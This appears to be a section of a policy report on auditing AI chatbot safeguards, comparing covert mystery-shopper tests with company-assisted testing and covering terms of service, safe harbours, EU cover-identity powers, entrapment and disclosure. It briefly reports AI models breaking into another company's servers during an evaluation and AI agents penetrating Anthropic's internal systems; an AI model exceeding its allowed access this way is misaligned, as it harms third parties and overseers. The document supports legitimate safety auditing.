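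## Who may test covertly, and when is open access better?

Anyone with a customer account can send test requests to a chatbot, but a private auditor who does so usually breaks the company's terms and can lose the account. Regulators are in a stronger position, and some in the European Union have explicit legal power to obtain products under a false identity. Covert tests are the best way to see what customers get. Open access, where the company knows about the test and helps with it, is better for testing dangerous topics and learning why a safeguard failed.

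### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that finds weaknesses in safeguards. The usage policies in those terms generally forbid trying to get harmful output, even when the output would be legal. A mystery shopper who plainly asks for a scam message can therefore break the terms, as a red team does.

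The most likely penalty is a ban. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work. It gave no warnings or refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also banned the artist's credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. A ban is also an audit finding, and is worth recording with the number of harmful requests that triggered it.

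Testers could also be sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how these laws apply to someone who only types requests into a chatbot. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged in its defence that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

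Longpre and colleagues relied partly on their own experience and informal talks with peers, so they can't say how often companies punish researchers. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and Golchin and Wetter tested commercial models from several companies. The terms still deter some researchers. Young left out OpenAI's moderation service and Anthropic's classifiers because the terms restricted adversarial testing, so his study can't show whether commercial filters hold up better on new prompts.

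### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research within published rules, and would waive any terms that forbid such research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore any account it had suspended wrongly. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

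A safe harbour gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides whether they acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. Their safe harbours covered traditional security problems, such as account break-ins, but not attempts to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, although they thought the scope was still ambiguous.

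Companies have since started paying some outsiders to test safeguards. Axios's *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that Anthropic was trying this when no technology company had a formal scheme for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. A later round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), was invitation-only. Such a scheme protects the people it admits, but a journalist or university team that wants to test without asking first needs a safe harbour.

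Authorised testers can also be easy to recognise. Anthropic's general bug bounty, which pays for reports of security flaws, requires researchers to open accounts with an email address issued by HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme. This helps Anthropic investigate reports, but in a covert audit it would let Anthropic identify the auditor, as Uber identified Portland's officials.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to protect researchers' accounts. The first is for universities or other trusted bodies to approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company can trace to the approving body. Anyone who uses such a key reveals the test to the company. The second, an appeal after a suspension, suits covert work much better. The auditor could use ordinary accounts, lodge a list of them with a third party beforehand, and reveal an account only if the company bans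 it.

A company's permission to test its model does not exempt testers from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues warn that in some places it is illegal to make a model generate certain content, particularly images and video, even to test the model. A private auditor therefore can't simply check whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, to protect testers by law.

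### Buying under a cover identity

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1020 governs market surveillance, which means checks on products already on sale. Article 14 requires every member state to let its authorities, at a minimum, make unannounced on-site inspections, acquire product samples "including under a cover identity", and reverse-engineer those samples. A member state may require court approval first, and the authorities must use their powers in proportion to the harm.

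The regulation was evidently written for physical goods, but the EU's AI Act applies it to AI systems. Article 74 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets authorities conduct unannounced inspections and use cover identities remotely, so an official could presumably open a chatbot account under an invented name. For the general-purpose models underlying such products, Article 92 instead lets the European Commission request access from the company, which then knows about the test.

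These powers exist to enforce legal requirements. If no law requires a chatbot to refuse a certain request, an official who gets an answer has found a weakness but not a violation. Regulation 2019/1020 also covers products that endanger users under "conditions which can be reasonably foreseen". That wording seems to fit a mystery shopper's ordinary requests better than an elaborate jailbreak.

Except in urgent cases, Article 18 gives the company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority issues any order. So the authority can keep the test secret while it gathers evidence, but usually has to disclose its grounds before it acts.

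The Commission has already used mystery shopping against a large online shopping company, under a different law. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that an independent testing organisation bought products from Temu on the Commission's behalf. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or posed a choking hazard.

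The Commission fined Temu for its risk assessment, not for the individual chargers and toys. Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of testing its own site, and the Commission used the purchases to show that it had seriously underestimated the danger. An AI regulator could use a covert audit in the same way if the law required companies to assess their safeguards properly. But the shoppers chose certain kinds of product, so their results don't give a failure rate for everything on Temu. The fine also came 19 months after proceedings opened, and an AI company might replace its model several times in that period.

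American audit rules rely more on access that the company knows about. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies can easily anticipate a yearly audit, and their staff know when an evaluator is in the building. Neither arrangement allows covert testing unless the auditors or evaluators may also use ordinary customer accounts without warning.

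### Entrapment

Fear of an entrapment defence helped make the official tobacco checks less realistic. Lee and colleagues, one of whom is a lawyer, argue that the fear was mostly unfounded. In US law, entrapment means officials induced someone to commit an offence that the person wouldn't otherwise have committed. Meeting that standard takes considerable pressure or coercion. A teenager who asks for cigarettes only gives the clerk an opportunity to break the law.

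The entrapment defence matters even less in administrative enforcement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can send a shop a warning letter, fine it or stop it from selling tobacco, but it can't send anyone to prison. It doesn't have to prove that the clerk knew the buyer was underage, and the hearing uses a lower standard of evidence than a criminal court. By 2016, no shop had raised the defence against the FDA's checks.

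An AI regulator should therefore decide what kind of legal case its audits will support before it writes the script. If the law makes the company responsible for what its chatbot provides, and the penalty is a fine, the tester can probably act like a real customer by giving an invented name and a plausible reason and asking a follow-up question. If the results could lead to a criminal prosecution, the regulator may need a stricter script for those cases. It shouldn't use that script to estimate how often customers receive harmful help, which is in effect what the tobacco programmes did. Auditors who measure failure rates but don't impose penalties don't need the stricter script.

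Even where entrapment is no defence, a tester can be too persistent. Rephrasing a refused request 50 times shows how a system responds to determined attackers, but the company could fairly object if a regulator presented the result as the experience of ordinary customers. Lee and colleagues' findings also concern American law, and other countries may have different rules.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

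A dispute in October 2026 showed how permission to test can break down. Cathedral, a new security company, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for and report weaknesses. This permission is general, so an authorised test can still come as a surprise.

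According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which summarised reporting by The Washington Post, Anthropic said Cathedral hadn't fully followed the programme's rules or disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

Cathedral and Anthropic also disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral called it a warning to American companies, and Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but not its models or customers' conversations with Claude. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported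 it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

Both sides could be partly right, since a tester can break the rules and still find a real weakness. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post, thought that the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

A covert safeguard audit is much less intrusive because the auditor uses the product as a customer and never enters the company's private systems. But a company could still make the same complaint about undisclosed activity. The auditor's best protection is to also give a complete log of requests and replies to the third party that holds the account list.

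### Matching the access to the question

Cooperation gives an auditor information that customers never see. Longpre and colleagues note that when a commercial chatbot blocks a request, an outsider often can't tell whether a filter caught it, the model refused or the app cut off the reply. With the company's help, an auditor can find out, keep the model unchanged during the test and look at the monitoring records. Engineers can also start fixing any problems the same day.

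Open access is also safer for the most dangerous topics. If a chatbot gives a covert tester usable instructions for a biological weapon, those instructions are then on the tester's computer and perhaps a grader's. A company or government laboratory can run the same test in a closed environment, with cleared staff and rules for deleting the output.

The weakness of cooperative testing is that the company can choose the testers, the version and the date, and has time to prepare. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that researchers who knew OpenAI's staff got into its access programmes more easily. A covert auditor doesn't need to be on good terms with the company and tests the version the company actually sells.

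| What the auditor wants to know | Better access |
|---|---|
| How often ordinary customers get help with scams | Covert |
| Whether parents receive the alerts they were promised | Covert |
| Which safeguard let a harmful request through | Open |
| Whether the model could help to make a weapon | Open |
| Whether the company prepares for tests | Both, with the same kinds of request |
| Whether a repair works | Open for the reported examples, then covert with fresh ones |

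Finding out whether the company prepares for tests is the strongest reason to keep both kinds, since neither can show it alone.

### Harm to other people

Some tests can hurt people who never agreed to take part, even when the tester is open with the company. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that OpenAI's models also broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Auditors testing an AI agent that can send email or browse the web should give it only addresses and websites they control. Image tests should use photographs of consenting adults, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok.

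Testers also need protection. Lee and colleagues say that a programme that employs young smokers has a duty to help them quit. An audit in which people spend weeks posing as suicidal teenagers probably creates a similar duty, and the organiser should offer testers support and let them stop at any time.

Covert tests also take up the time of a company's safety staff. Suppose an audit sends 300 harmful requests, one in ten goes to a human reviewer, and each review takes 15 minutes. That is seven and a half hours of work, which is easy to justify once. If 20 groups ran similar audits every month, reviewers would lose 150 hours a month that could have gone to real cases. Auditors could reduce the burden by sharing results and sending no more requests than their sample size calculation requires.

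A fake emergency is more serious than a wasted review. If a tester poses as a teenager and describes a suicide plan, the company might call the police. The third party that holds the list of test accounts could run a phone line that staff can use to check an account before calling. Confirming a test account would reveal it, and the auditor would have to stop using it, but the rest of the audit could continue. The company would need to know about the line in advance, but from this it would learn only that audits happen.

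### Telling the company before the public

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before publishing. Young did something similar, notifying organisations that used the filters and withholding his detailed prompt templates.

Reporting a flaw privately doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built on a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI to other systems. Fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported only privately had not yet been fixed. This is a reason to set a deadline when reporting a flaw, though it doesn't prove that publicity speeds up repairs, because researchers often wait for a fix before they publish.

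The usual 90-day delay before publication may be too long for a failure rate. Publishing that a chatbot blocks 70% of requests for scam messages helps criminals much less than publishing the prompts would, and customers may want to know the rate straight away. Ten working days, the minimum that Regulation 2019/1020 gives companies to respond, would be a reasonable starting point for the rate, with a longer delay for any examples.

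Those ten days can also improve the report. The company may point out a problem with some of the tests, as OpenAI did when it told the Youth AI Safety Institute about the delay in its parental alerts. But the company could also use the time to repair the product and then deny the original result, so the auditor should file the transcripts and the block rate with the third party before contacting the company. The published report can then give the block rate on the test date and say separately what the company has fixed since.
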